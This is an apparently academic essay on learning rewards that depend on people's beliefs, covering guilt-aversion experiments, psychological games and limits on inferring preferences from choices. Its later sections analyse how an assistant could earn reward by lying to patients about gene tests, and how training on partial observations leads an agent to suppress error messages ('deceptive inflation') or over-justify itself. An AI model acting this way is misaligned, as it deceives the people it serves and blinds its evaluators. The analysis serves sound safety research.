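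In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tried to remove this effect by telling decision-makers what their partners had said they expected, instead of having them guess. They ran three experiments, one in which a person divided money with a recipient and two with trust games. Generosity had almost no relation to expectations. This is strong evidence that false consensus had inflated the earlier correlation, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of people who respond to expectations in opposite ways.

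Later experimenters looked at individuals for this reason. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023), in *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, had each second mover decide at every level of another player's expectation, so false consensus can't produce a pattern in that person's choices. The second mover received 25 tokens and either kept 20 of them or passed them all on, and the experimenters doubled whatever was passed on. About 26 percent of second movers behaved as guilt aversion predicts, twice as many as showed all other unselfish responses to expectations combined.

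But their results also contradict the guilt formula. In some versions of the game, the second mover could respond to the expectation of a player who had nothing at stake. That player's payment could not fall short of what they expected, so the formula gives zero guilt, yet about as many second movers were guilt-averse as in the other versions. Attanasi and colleagues conclude that people respond to what someone expects them to do, even if the money goes to a third person. They compare this to the guilt of ignoring a dead person's wishes about their estate. The formula also fails when expectations are very high. Attanasi and colleagues cite three studies in which people gave less when recipients expected too little or too much.

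The main rival to guilt aversion uses only outcomes. According to models of inequality aversion, people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, having more:

utility = own money − a × (amount one is behind) − b × (amount one is ahead)

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* reports averages of 0.467 for a and 0.331 for b, with wide variation between people and studies. The average b is enough to explain sharing in the example above, because keeping the $14 is worth 14 − 0.331 × 14, or about 9.4, which is less than the 10 from sharing. A person with average inequality aversion would share regardless of what the other player expected, and a learner with a reward over outcomes would predict this correctly.

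In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) designed a test in which the two theories predict opposite changes. The 128 participants in Italy made their choices in pairs, and half of them faced each set of payments.

| | Original payments | First player's stakes doubled |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops | €4 each | €8 for the first, €4 for the second |
| Second player shares | €8 each | €16 for the first, €8 for the second |
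| Second player takes | €0 for the first, €11 for the second | €0 for the first, €11 for the second |

Sharing costs the second player €3 in both columns. When the stakes are doubled, the first player has more to lose, so guilt should make sharing more common. But sharing then leaves the second player €8 behind the first, so inequality aversion should make it less common. Sharing fell from 44.1 to 20.3 percent.

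The guilt account fails even after allowing for lower expectations. Second players thought that first players put the chance of sharing at 35 percent with the original payments and 20 percent with doubled stakes. Taking would then cause an average disappointment of 0.35 × 8 = €2.80 with the original payments and 0.20 × 16 = €3.20 with doubled stakes, so guilt should still have been slightly stronger with doubled stakes. The average estimates of inequality aversion do fit, because they make sharing worth 8 against about 7.4 for taking with the original payments, and about 4.3 against 7.4 with doubled stakes.

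Attanasi and colleagues, by contrast, classed fewer than 5 percent of their second movers as averse to inequality. Differences between the games probably explain much of this gap. In Attanasi's games, the players could not make any two payments equal or change who was richest, so those who disliked inequality had little reason to choose differently. In Stringhi's, sharing could leave the sharer with half as much as the other player. Together, the experiments make it likely that a minority of people adjust their behavior to what others expect. But they give a learner no good reason to assume this of any particular person, and they show that much apparent guilt can be concern about how the money is divided.

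### Guilt in artificial agents

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) used these ideas in simulations. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, they built guilt aversion into agents that learn by trial and error. The agents played the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and trapping a hare. In one version, they get 40 each if both hunt the stag and 20 each if both trap hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 30. Hunting the stag together is best for both, but an agent that expects its partner to trap a hare does better by trapping one too, so a pair can get stuck trapping hares.

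Each agent estimated what its partner would do and what its partner expected it to do. From these it calculated the reward its partner expected, and it subtracted θ times any shortfall from its own reward. Suppose an agent thinks that its partner will trap a hare but expects a reward of 25. If the agent also traps a hare, the partner gets 20, 5 less than expected, so the agent's reward is 20 − 5θ. If the agent hunts the stag, it gets 0, but the partner gets 30 and there is no guilt penalty. When θ is above 4, the agent hunts the stag, and trapping hares is no longer an equilibrium.

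The extra reward helps only if the partner expects more than 20, because otherwise trapping a hare doesn't disappoint the partner. In the simulations, guilt-averse agents that tracked their partners' expectations learned to cooperate more often than those that did not, especially when both agents started out unlikely to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues set θ at 200 in that comparison and let each agent see whether the other's policy was cooperative. They used guilt to get agents to cooperate and did not infer it from a person's behaviour.

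In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) extended PRISM-games, a program that checks how systems with several decision-makers will behave, so that it can find the equilibria of psychological games. They used it to study traffic situations in which road users care about what others expect, which is relevant to self-driving cars.

They also work through an example from Geanakoplos and colleagues, in which a proposal goes at random to one of two reviewers. One reviewer always rejects. The other gets 1 for rejecting and 6p for accepting, where p is the chance of acceptance that the proposer is thought to expect. The proposer gets 1 + 2p from an acceptance and −8p from a rejection, because hope makes success more pleasant and failure much more painful. The game has three equilibria, in which the persuadable reviewer never accepts, accepts a third of the time, or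 always accepts. The proposer's average payoffs are 0, −0.89 and −1 respectively. The equilibrium with the most acceptances is therefore the worst for the proposer, and an assistant that counted acceptances would steer towards it.

To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that everyone's beliefs are correct and replaces each belief with the actual probability of the action. It also requires someone to supply the payoffs, which a value learner would have to work out.

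### Putting beliefs into the state

Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass weaken the claim that outcome rewards can't express these motives. They start from Bayesian games, a standard tool for situations where players are unsure of the facts. Payoffs in these games depend on the players' actions and on a state, which determines what each player believes about the facts.

This is already enough to model embarrassment. In their 2016 paper, a student who doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question can guess or pass. Passing is worth −2 and a right answer is worth 5. A wrong answer is worth −5 if a classmate doesn't know the answer either, and −15 if the classmate does. Guessing is therefore worth 0 on average when the classmate doesn't know the answer and −5 when the classmate does, so the student guesses in the first case and passes in the second. The classmate's belief affects the payoff, but no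 special theory is needed because the belief is about a fact outside the game.

Guilt and surprise depend on beliefs about what a player will do, but the states of a Bayesian game don't record players' actions. Simply adding each player's action to the state makes it hard to test whether that action is best. Testing whether sharing money is best, for example, requires asking what would happen if the player kept it while everyone's beliefs stayed the same, which makes no sense if the state already fixes the action as sharing.

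Bjorndahl and colleagues record a player's intended action in the state and treat the actual action separately. Other players' beliefs are about the intention. In the trust game, the state might contain the second player's intention to share and the first player's 90 percent confidence in it. One can then calculate the second player's payoff from keeping the money instead, without changing the state. An equilibrium is a set of intentions that nobody wants to depart from once everyone knows them. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that every psychological game has an equivalent game of this kind, with matching equilibria. The new games can be small, since a few states may be enough to represent an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

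The claim therefore holds only if "outcome" is defined narrowly, as what everyone did and received. The bravery game shows that no reward function over outcomes in this sense can represent the player's preferences. An ordinary reward function can express guilt if outcomes also include what people believe and intend. *Language-based Games* makes the general point that a player can prefer one situation to another only if the language of the game can describe the difference. A learner whose inputs are fares and tips cannot represent what the driver expected.

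Battigalli and Dufwenberg object to a related trick, in which a theorist gives a passive onlooker an imaginary action of reporting their belief, so that the payoff can depend on the report. They say this confuses formalism with reality, because the onlooker does nothing. Their objection is weaker against Bjorndahl and colleagues, whose states contain intentions and beliefs that people really have.

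The rewriting also shows that a designer has to choose what the traveller's guilt depends on. It could depend on what the driver really expected, which is a fact outside the traveller's head, so a state-based reward, u(s), can include it. Or it could depend on what the traveller thinks the driver expected, which makes the reward belief-dependent, R(s, b). Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that both versions lead a guilt-averse player to the same choices, because someone who doesn't know another person's expectation has to act on an estimate of it.

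The two versions would lead an assistant to act differently. Suppose θ is 1.5 and the driver expects $10. If the assistant reports this honestly, the traveller pays $10 and feels no guilt, and the reward is −10. If it falsely reports that drivers here expect $4, the traveller pays $4. When the reward depends on the traveller's belief, the lie raises the reward to −4. When it depends on the driver's real expectation, the driver is $6 short and the reward is −4 − 9 = −13, so the assistant does better by telling the truth. Using the real expectation therefore protects the traveller from being deceived, but it does not protect the driver, because under either version the assistant could also reach −4 by persuading the driver beforehand to expect only $4.

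## Whether behaviour can reveal that a person values a belief

Suppose a person with an even chance of carrying the gene turns down a free test. Knowing the result would help them plan, which is worth 1 to them, but the test would take a morning, which they value at 0.5. At least three explanations fit the refusal.

The person may dread the result. If dread is 10b², the test raises it by 2.5 on average, far more than planning is worth. Or they may feel no dread but expect to lose insurance worth 5 if the result is positive, which is also an average loss of 2.5. Or they may wrongly think nobody can do anything with the result, so the test would waste a morning.

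A good assistant would leave the frightened person alone, find the insured person a clinic that reports only to patients, and tell the mistaken person how the result could be useful. The refusal alone doesn't show which response is right, but the person's answers to further offers would.

| Further offer | Dreads the result | Fears losing insurance | Thinks the test is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
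| An anonymous test | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| An explanation of how the result helps with planning | Still refuses | Still refuses | Accepts |
| An anonymous result from blood already drawn, which the person can hear for free or pay a little not to hear | Pays | Listens | Doesn't pay |

Ganguly and Tasoff's herpes experiment is better evidence of dread than an ordinary refusal because it closely resembled the last offer. Still, each new offer rules out only some of the other explanations. Even someone who pays to avoid the result may doubt the promise of anonymity or overestimate how bad they would feel.

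### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that observing behaviour alone cannot determine what a person values. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which represents the reasoning, habits and biases that turn wants into actions. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

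A person who pays not to hear a medical test result may dread bad news and choose rationally to avoid it. They may instead care only about their health, but have a planner (the process that turns preferences into choices) that is biased towards avoiding bad news. Or they may enjoy dread and have a planner that always picks the option they like least. All three descriptions predict the same choices in every situation.

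Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not eliminate the last description, although it sounds absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. Some useless explanations are even shorter than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just acts, or wants only to do each thing they do. A realistic account of someone's biases takes much longer to write down. The argument depends on the choice of programming language, and they defend it only for reasonable ones.

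Learners need assumptions about rewards or planners that they cannot get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. For example, the economic and machine-learning methods that Rawat and Rust survey assume that people maximise expected reward. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some normative assumptions.

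Belief-dependent rewards make it harder to choose an assumption. When someone pays to avoid useful information, a designer who assumes that people are mostly rational will tend to conclude that the person values a belief, while one who assumes that people care only about the world will conclude that the person is biased. Behaviour cannot show which designer is right. But the theorem doesn't make all assumptions equally good, because if it did, no one could learn that a friend dislikes pain.

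### What choosing a test cannot show

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) proved in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* that choices between sources of information don't reveal which beliefs a person likes, even if the learner may assume that people are rational, follow Bayes' rule, and care about their beliefs. The table compares a person who dreads carrying the gene with one who would love to carry it.

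| | Dreads carrying the gene: −10b² | Hopes to carry it: 20b − 10b² |
|---|---|---|
| No test (b = 0.5) | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Negative result (b = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Positive result (b = 1) | −10 | 10 |
| Average after the test | −5 | 5 |
| Change caused by the test | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Both people refuse the test and would give up as much as 2.5 units of reward to avoid it. They would also agree about every other test at every starting belief, because their rewards differ by 20b and the average value of b after a test equals its value before. Choices between tests can therefore show how sharply a person's reward curves as b rises, but not whether it increases or decreases.

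Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a patient who may have either a shorter life of good quality or a longer life of poor quality. An observer can't tell which the patient hopes for, even by watching the patient choose between medical tests. Similarly, a left-wing reader and a right-wing reader who each enjoy feeling vindicated may pick the same newspaper.

A person's choices between tests do not reveal the simple dread of 20b that made forgery attractive in the first gene example. An assistant that can deceive people needs to know about such feelings. If it is rewarded for pleasant beliefs, it gets more reward by forging a negative result for the person who dreads carrying the gene and a positive one for the person who hopes to carry it.

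An honest adviser has a related problem in deciding how much to tell someone. *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (Caplin and Leahy, 2004) showed that when beliefs affect well-being, the adviser cannot use a utility function built on standard revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose, to decide this. Suppose a doctor already knows that the result is positive, and the patient will stay at b = 0.5 if the doctor says nothing. In the table, telling the person with dread leaves them 7.5 worse off, but telling the person who hopes to carry the gene leaves them 2.5 better off. Patients can choose whether to take a test, but they cannot choose whether to hear bad news without already knowing what it is.

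Other choices might reveal more. Suppose the disease would not start for twenty years, and doctors could repair the gene equally well now or in ten. Someone who pays extra for the early repair probably wants to avoid ten years of dread. A learner could use that payment to estimate how unpleasant the belief is, provided the person isn't just worried that the clinic will close.

Eliaz and Spiegler also argue that anticipation fails to explain some of the behaviour that inspired the theory. One example is a patient who wants the most accurate test available when nearly sure of being healthy, but avoids accurate tests when nearly sure of being ill. Tilting the curve that relates the patient's feelings to their beliefs doesn't change which test they choose, so one can tilt it until certainty of health and certainty of illness are both worth 0. A fully accurate test always leads to one of these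 certainties, so it is worth 0 whatever the patient believed beforehand.

Suppose the patient is nearly sure of being healthy. For any intermediate belief, such as b = 0.7, some less accurate test would leave them either at that belief or certain of health. If they prefer the accurate test to all such tests, every intermediate belief must be worth 0 or less. The accurate test must then be at least as good as any other even when they are nearly sure of being ill, so their preference can't reverse.

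Schweizer and Szech's reply, that patients may prefer tests with clear good news and vague bad news, is consistent with this proof. Suppose the tilted curve is below 0 for low values of b and above 0 for high ones. A patient offered only the accurate test or no test would accept when hopeful and refuse when gloomy, but wouldn't consider the accurate test the best of all possible tests. A learner that had observed only choices between the accurate test and no test could not use Eliaz and Spiegler's result to rule out anticipation.

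Eliaz and Spiegler find it highly intuitive that fear makes people avoid information. They think the best way to keep this idea is to stop assuming that people follow Bayes' rule.

### Choices that would separate beliefs from tastes

*Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025) uses departures from Bayes' rule to identify what a person believes, what they like, and how they distort evidence. Salonia studies choices between "contingent menus", which determine both what a person will learn and what they can do afterwards. For example, an investor who opens a banking app may see good news and a menu of investments, while one who leaves it closed learns nothing and can do nothing.

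In Salonia's model, people are tempted to believe the most pleasant thing that the news has not ruled out. They know what Bayes' rule recommends, and compromise by choosing the option with the highest score:

score = expected utility under the Bayesian belief + α × expected utility under the pleasant belief

α measures the strength of the temptation. Resisting it also makes the person worse off, by α times the difference in value between the best available option and the one they choose, with both valued under the pleasant belief.

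Suppose the app's news leaves a 50 percent chance of a good market. An investment gains 10 in a good market and loses 14 otherwise, so it loses 2 on average. The investor would like to be certain that the market is good, and with that certainty they would expect to gain 10. If α is 0.5, investing scores −2 + 0.5 × 10 = 3 and doing nothing scores 0, so they invest. If they foresee this, they would pay up to 2 beforehand for a version of the app that shows the same news but blocks the investment. If α is 0.1, investing scores −2 + 0.1 × 10 = −1, so they hold back. But resisting lowers their score by 0.1 × 10 = 1, so they would still pay up to 1 for the block. A Bayesian investor would pay nothing for it.

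This demand for commitment is the main test of the theory. When a package leaves only one option, wishful thinking has no later decision to distort, so a person's choices between such packages reveal their ordinary tastes and their feelings about information. How much they would give up to remove other options reveals α, and the options they want removed reveal which beliefs tempt them. The distorted beliefs need not average to the starting belief, so the slope that Eliaz and Spiegler could not detect now affects choices.

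Salonia proves that a person's choices fit the model if and only if they satisfy eight conditions. Five are fairly ordinary. The person ranks all packages consistently, small changes don't suddenly reverse the ranking, at least some outcomes are better than others, every state matters, and the ranking of menus of fixed outcomes is the same in every state. The other three do more of the work:

- Mixing the same third package into two others doesn't change which of them is better, as long as the mixing leaves what each menu tells the person unchanged.
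- Adding a worse menu to a better one never helps, and may hurt by creating temptation.
- Temptation disappears when the same option is best under both the Bayesian and the pleasant belief.

The last condition lets the learner attribute the temptation to wishful thinking rather than, say, a sudden taste for spending. If someone's choices violate any of the conditions, the learner can reject the model for that person.

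Few existing records contain choices that would reveal whether a person values a belief. Salonia sketches an experiment in which people decide how much of $10 to give a stranger, without knowing how much of each dollar will arrive. In the model's example, the best gift is $5 if a fifth arrives and $8 if half does. People could choose whether to learn the share, and whether to commit beforehand to a gift for each possible share. Someone who chooses both to learn the share and to commit beforehand expects to distort the information. A personal assistant could collect similar choices by offering to lock in people's plans before it shows them their bank balance or medical news. But people would have to foresee their own wishful thinking, and many do so only partly.

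The decisive gene test would be of little use for this method, because a conclusive result leaves no room for the person to distort their belief. The learner would need less conclusive evidence, such as the early sign that moves b from 1/2 to 2/3, followed by a decision that false hope could make worse, such as when to retire. Salonia's conditions are also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Under these conditions, the plan made in advance counts as what the person wants, and the later optimism counts as a temptation. Someone who trusted the optimistic self more would reach a different conclusion about what to help the person do.

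### Hope as a means to something else

A learner can also wrongly conclude that a person values hope for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health. Similarly, a patient may prefer a hopeful conversation with a doctor only because it suggests that they will recover.

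Common methods of reward learning tend to confuse what people value in itself with what they value for what it leads to. These methods ask people to choose between two short clips and assume that each choice depends only on the reward received during the clips, although people also care about what will happen next. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, a clip's value is the reward it contains plus the future reward expected from its final state. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, a learner with enough data mistakes expected future reward for the reward itself. This happens because the reward in the shared starting state cancels out, so only the future reward expected from the next state affects the choice. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of the two.

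Even a small mixture can do great harm. Suppose a holiday has a reward of 100 but is possible only about once in 1,000 days, and a day of packing has a reward of −1. People like to see a packed suitcase because it means a holiday is coming. If the learner credits packing with a reward of 5, an assistant can get 5 a day by keeping the person packing forever, compared with about 0.1 a day from taking holidays. The person actually gets −1 a day and never goes on holiday. Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple three-state world, and expect similar failures wherever the real reward is rare and the step that raises hope of it is easy to repeat.

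Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, offer a remedy, which is to learn the reward and the promise separately:

value of a clip = sum of rewards during it + V(final state)

Here V is the future reward the person expects. In one example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly thinks the left edge connects to the right may prefer a clip in which the robot moves away from the treasure. A learner that assumes the person knows the grid will infer that they like the left edge, while one that fits V separately can attribute the choice to the mistaken expectation and still recover the desire for treasure.

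The theorem's two main assumptions are that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures, and that the person's choices between clips reflect the futures they imagine will follow. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and values of V together fit all the person's preferences between clips, that reward function is a correct one, even if the person's expectations are wrong.

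This suggests a test of whether people value hope. People compare two stories in which the patient learns the same result and ends in the same state, but spends the preceding month hopeful in one and anxious in the other. V is the same for both endings, so it cancels, and any remaining preference must come from the month itself. Patients can't choose their beliefs in this way, but people can compare the stories, so their comparisons can reveal something that real choices between medical tests cannot, if they judge the stories as the test requires.

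### Avoiding disappointment

People may also avoid information because they dislike being disappointed. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that people and animals pursue goals that they expect to turn out better than predicted. At each step, the prediction error is the reward received plus the new estimate of the future, minus the old estimate. When one adds up these errors, each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. With a discount for delay, and with the estimates held fixed, this leaves:

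expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

Suppose someone at risk estimates the value of their future at 80 when it is really 60. Their expected prediction error is −20, so they tend to avoid news that would correct the estimate. Someone who estimates 40 has an expected error of +20 and tends to seek news. Gershman notes that this fits people at risk of Huntington's disease, who underestimate their risk and avoid testing. Gershman also uses this idea to explain why pigeons gave up half their food for lights that signalled in advance whether food was coming, by assuming that the birds had underestimated their reward.

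A learner can separate this explanation from dread only if it knows the person's estimate and how accurate it is. Someone with an accurate estimate has an expected error of 0, so Gershman's rule gives them no reason to refuse a test, but a person whose dread is 10b² would still refuse. Aileen, who valued hope despite probably having the gene, does not seem to have been too optimistic.

The right way to help also depends on which explanation is correct. Encouragement is pleasant in itself if the person enjoys hope, but if they mainly dislike disappointment, it makes the eventual disappointment worse by raising their estimate. An assistant rewarded according to Gershman's formula might even lower the person's expectations, because a lower estimate increases the reward.

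### Inferring concern for reputation

With suitable assumptions, a learner can infer from a single choice that a person cares about other people's beliefs. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied a game from the British television show *Golden Balls* in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never earns a player less than splitting, yet players on the show split about half the time.

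In the model, each player has three basic motives: to gain money, to avoid taking more than the other player, and to avoid getting less. Players also have three reputational motives. They want the audience to think that they aren't greedy, don't take advantage of others, and don't let others take advantage of them. To choose, a player imagines what the audience would infer about their basic motives from each action, so the reward depends on the player's second-order beliefs. Given an action, the model uses Bayes' rule to infer the player's likely motives and what they expected the other player to do.

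Houlihan and colleagues showed people a player's choice and asked what the player cared about. People inferred that players who split cared more about not seeming greedy or exploitative, and that players who stole cared more about not seeming easy to exploit. The model's inferences were similar.

The researchers then tested whether these motives help predict emotions. They used the predictions of 554 people to learn how motives and outcomes relate to 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and embarrassment. They tested the model against predictions by another 1,512 people about 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description, such as a city council member about to run for higher office. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the predictions of those 1,512 people.

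| Version of the model | Agreement on emotions | Agreement on how a described player differs from a typical one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Does not infer motives from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Includes only money | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The full model clearly does better than the money-only version. But that version leaves out fairness as well as reputation, so the comparison doesn't show how much reputation adds. Much of the apparent guilt in Stringhi's trust game turned out to be concern about unequal payments, so fairness could account for much of the improvement here. A better comparison would remove only the reputation motives, or have the same people play both in private and in front of an audience.

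The model also predicts what observers think players feel, but Houlihan and colleagues did not test whether the observers were right. They note that much simpler models can predict the choices in such games. They added the extra motives to explain the emotions that people expected, which suggests that a learner should collect data on more than choices. The model's starting assumptions about what players want also came from people's judgements. Using such judgements is a practical way to supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, but if people are wrong about why others split the money, the learner will be wrong too.

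## How a reward can be satisfied by changing beliefs

Suppose a person with an even chance of carrying the gene feels dread of 10b, where b is the probability they assign to carrying it, and an assistant earns reward equal to any reduction in that dread. The assistant tells everybody "you are clear", whatever their test found. If the person believes it, b falls from 0.5 to 0, their dread falls from 5 to 0, and the assistant gains 5. If the person knows that the assistant tells everybody this, they learn nothing from hearing it, so b stays at 0.5 and the assistant gains nothing.

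If a person knows the assistant's policy, the rule that fixes what it says in each situation, and updates by Bayes' rule, no policy can change their average belief. This property is called Bayes plausibility. Here the belief b still averages 0.5, so dread of 10b still averages 5. If dread follows a curve such as 10b², the assistant can still gain by choosing how much to reveal, without deceiving anyone.

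### When manipulation pays

An assistant can therefore lower this kind of dread only if the person misjudges its policy, updates badly, or has beliefs the assistant can alter directly.

Sensible people can misjudge an assistant's policy. Suppose that 80 of 100 assistants report test results honestly, the other 20 always say "you are clear", and nobody can tell which kind they have. Each assistant has one client, and half the clients in each group are carriers. The honest assistants tell 40 people that they are clear, and the dishonest ones tell 20. Of these 60 people, 10 are carriers, so anyone told they are clear should believe they are a carrier with probability b = 1/6, where dread is about 1.7. A dishonest assistant therefore gains about 3.3.

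This leaves the honest assistants' clients worse off. Half of them learn that they are carriers and feel dread of 10, while the other half get good news that they can't fully trust. Average dread among all these clients is 5.8, which is 0.8 more than if they had heard nothing. Across all 100 people, the gains and losses cancel exactly, so lying doesn't reduce dread overall. But an assistant rewarded only for reducing its own client's dread still has a reason to lie, and an honest assistant that can't commit itself to a policy has no easy way to distinguish itself from one that lies.

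Manipulation should produce the most reward when people check the truth late or never, because people correct their view of an assistant when they discover that it misled them. Someone who gets a bad restaurant recommendation finds out the same evening, but a disease carrier who gets bad medical advice may not find out until symptoms start twenty years later.

An assistant can also exploit poor updating without saying anything false. A month after getting bad news, the people in Zimmermann's experiment had mostly stopped taking it into account. Suppose everyone gets an honest gene test, and after a month the carriers have drifted from b = 1 to b = 0.7 while the others stay at 0. Average dread is 3.5 instead of 5. An assistant can get the reward for this drop by never mentioning a bad result again, even when the person is making plans that depend on it.

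Directly altering a person's beliefs requires no evidence. If the assistant gave someone a drug that erased their memory of a parent's illness, b would fall even if they had known beforehand that they would be given it. Following Bayes' rule would not prevent this, because the rule only governs how people respond to evidence.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Designers can create the same incentive by accident. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who cares only about the state of the world but sees only part of it. The evaluator compares two records of an AI agent's work, forms a belief about what happened in each, and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected reward. An ordinary learning algorithm treats each preference as a response to what really happened, as if the evaluator had seen everything. It therefore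 learns the perceived return, which is the total reward the evaluator believes the agent achieved. Lang and colleagues prove that if comparisons are unlimited and the evaluator's observations depend only on the state, training favours the policy with the highest average perceived return.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on a graphics card. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The evaluator reads only a log of messages, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. In one version, the evaluator subtracts another 1 for a hidden failure.

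Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. The perceived return is the average, −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure that is visible in the log.

| Policy | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
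| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary training selects the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent raises its perceived return by making the evaluator overestimate its actual return more. Hiding errors would benefit the agent here unless the evaluator believed that a silent log conceals a failure at least five times in six.

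An evaluator who is too suspicious can also distort training. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. Its true reward is 1, but the evaluator estimates it at −4.4. Openly attempting CUDA has a true and estimated reward of −2.5. Training therefore selects the open attempt, and the agent starts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up true reward to stop the evaluator from underestimating the agent. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

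The problem remains at every intermediate level of suspicion. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but hiding errors always looks better because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a much better one.

In another example, the agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. NumPy adds 5 if it works, which happens half the time, and subtracts 1 if it fails. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a verbose log, which the evaluator finds tiresome and values at −1. The best policy is to install NumPy without the log, for an average return of 3.

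If an evaluator is 90 percent sure that silence means success, an agent that skips NumPy gets a perceived return of 5.5, although its true return is 1. If the evaluator is only 10 percent sure, training selects the verbose log, which is worth 2.5. Training never selects the quiet installation, whatever the evaluator believes, because skipping NumPy produces the same silence with no risk of a visible error.

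### Why a worse policy must inflate or overjustify

Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case in which such training produces a policy that is worse than the best one. The proof starts from an identity that holds for the averages under any policy:

overestimate − underestimate = perceived return − true return

By assumption, the trained policy has a lower true return than the best policy. Its perceived return is at least as high, because training maximised perceived return. Both sides of the equation are therefore larger for the trained policy, so the evaluator must overestimate it by more, underestimate it by less, or both. In the CUDA example with even odds, the overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5. With the verbose log, the underestimate falls from 2.25 to 0.

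The proof is convincing partly because it holds whatever form the evaluator's beliefs take, and whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone. But the theorem doesn't show how often training goes wrong or how much reward it loses. Lang and colleagues also construct cases in which the evaluator overrates the best available action, so an overestimate isn't always a sign of harm.

Evaluators can't always fix the training by changing their rankings, because sometimes no ranking would lead the agent to the best action. Suppose an agent can choose A, B or C, where C is best. C usually produces an outcome that looks the same to the evaluator as B's, but it occasionally produces A's outcome instead. If the evaluator ranks the appearance shared by B and C above A's, training selects B, which produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator ranks it below A's, training selects A.

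The evaluator in these examples wants working software, which is a state-based reward, and the designers meant to train the agent on that reward. Nobody values a belief for its own sake. The learned reward depends on the evaluator's beliefs only because the learner made a wrong assumption about what the evaluator saw. The agent still has the same incentive as an assistant that tells everybody they are clear of the gene. In another of the examples, the agent sometimes starts in a bad situation that it didn't cause and gives up reward to conceal it, much as an assistant might conceal a gene that it didn't cause.

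Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and updates by Bayes' rule, the average perceived return equals the true return. They call this case unrealistic, since an evaluator who knew the policy that well could work out its value without watching the agent.

### Telling the learner what the evaluator believes

A learner with an accurate model of what the evaluator could see, and what they would conclude from it, can look for a reward that explains the evaluator's choices given those conclusions. Lang and colleagues tested this by giving the learner a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of event sequences, then calculating the best policy for the reward it learned. The table gives each policy's true return in brackets.

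| Task | Best policy | Ordinary training | Training that models the evaluator's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time; evaluator 50% sure that silence hides a failure | Show errors (3.5) | Hide errors (3) | Hide errors (3) |
| CUDA works 10% of the time; evaluator 90% sure that silence hides a failure | Stop (1) | Show errors (−2.5) | Stop (1) |
| NumPy; evaluator 90% sure that silence means success | Install quietly (3) | Skip it (1) | Install quietly (3) |
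| NumPy; evaluator 10% sure that silence means success | Install quietly (3) | Verbose log (2.5) | Install quietly (3) |

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary training did not produce it in any. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes, in the case where the CUDA installation rarely works, to luck.

Both CUDA cases are ambiguous even to a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, a learner could correctly value both at 11. It could also value success at 111 with error messages off and −89 with them on, which fits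 the choices just as well because the average is the same. An agent with this second reward would always switch error messages off.

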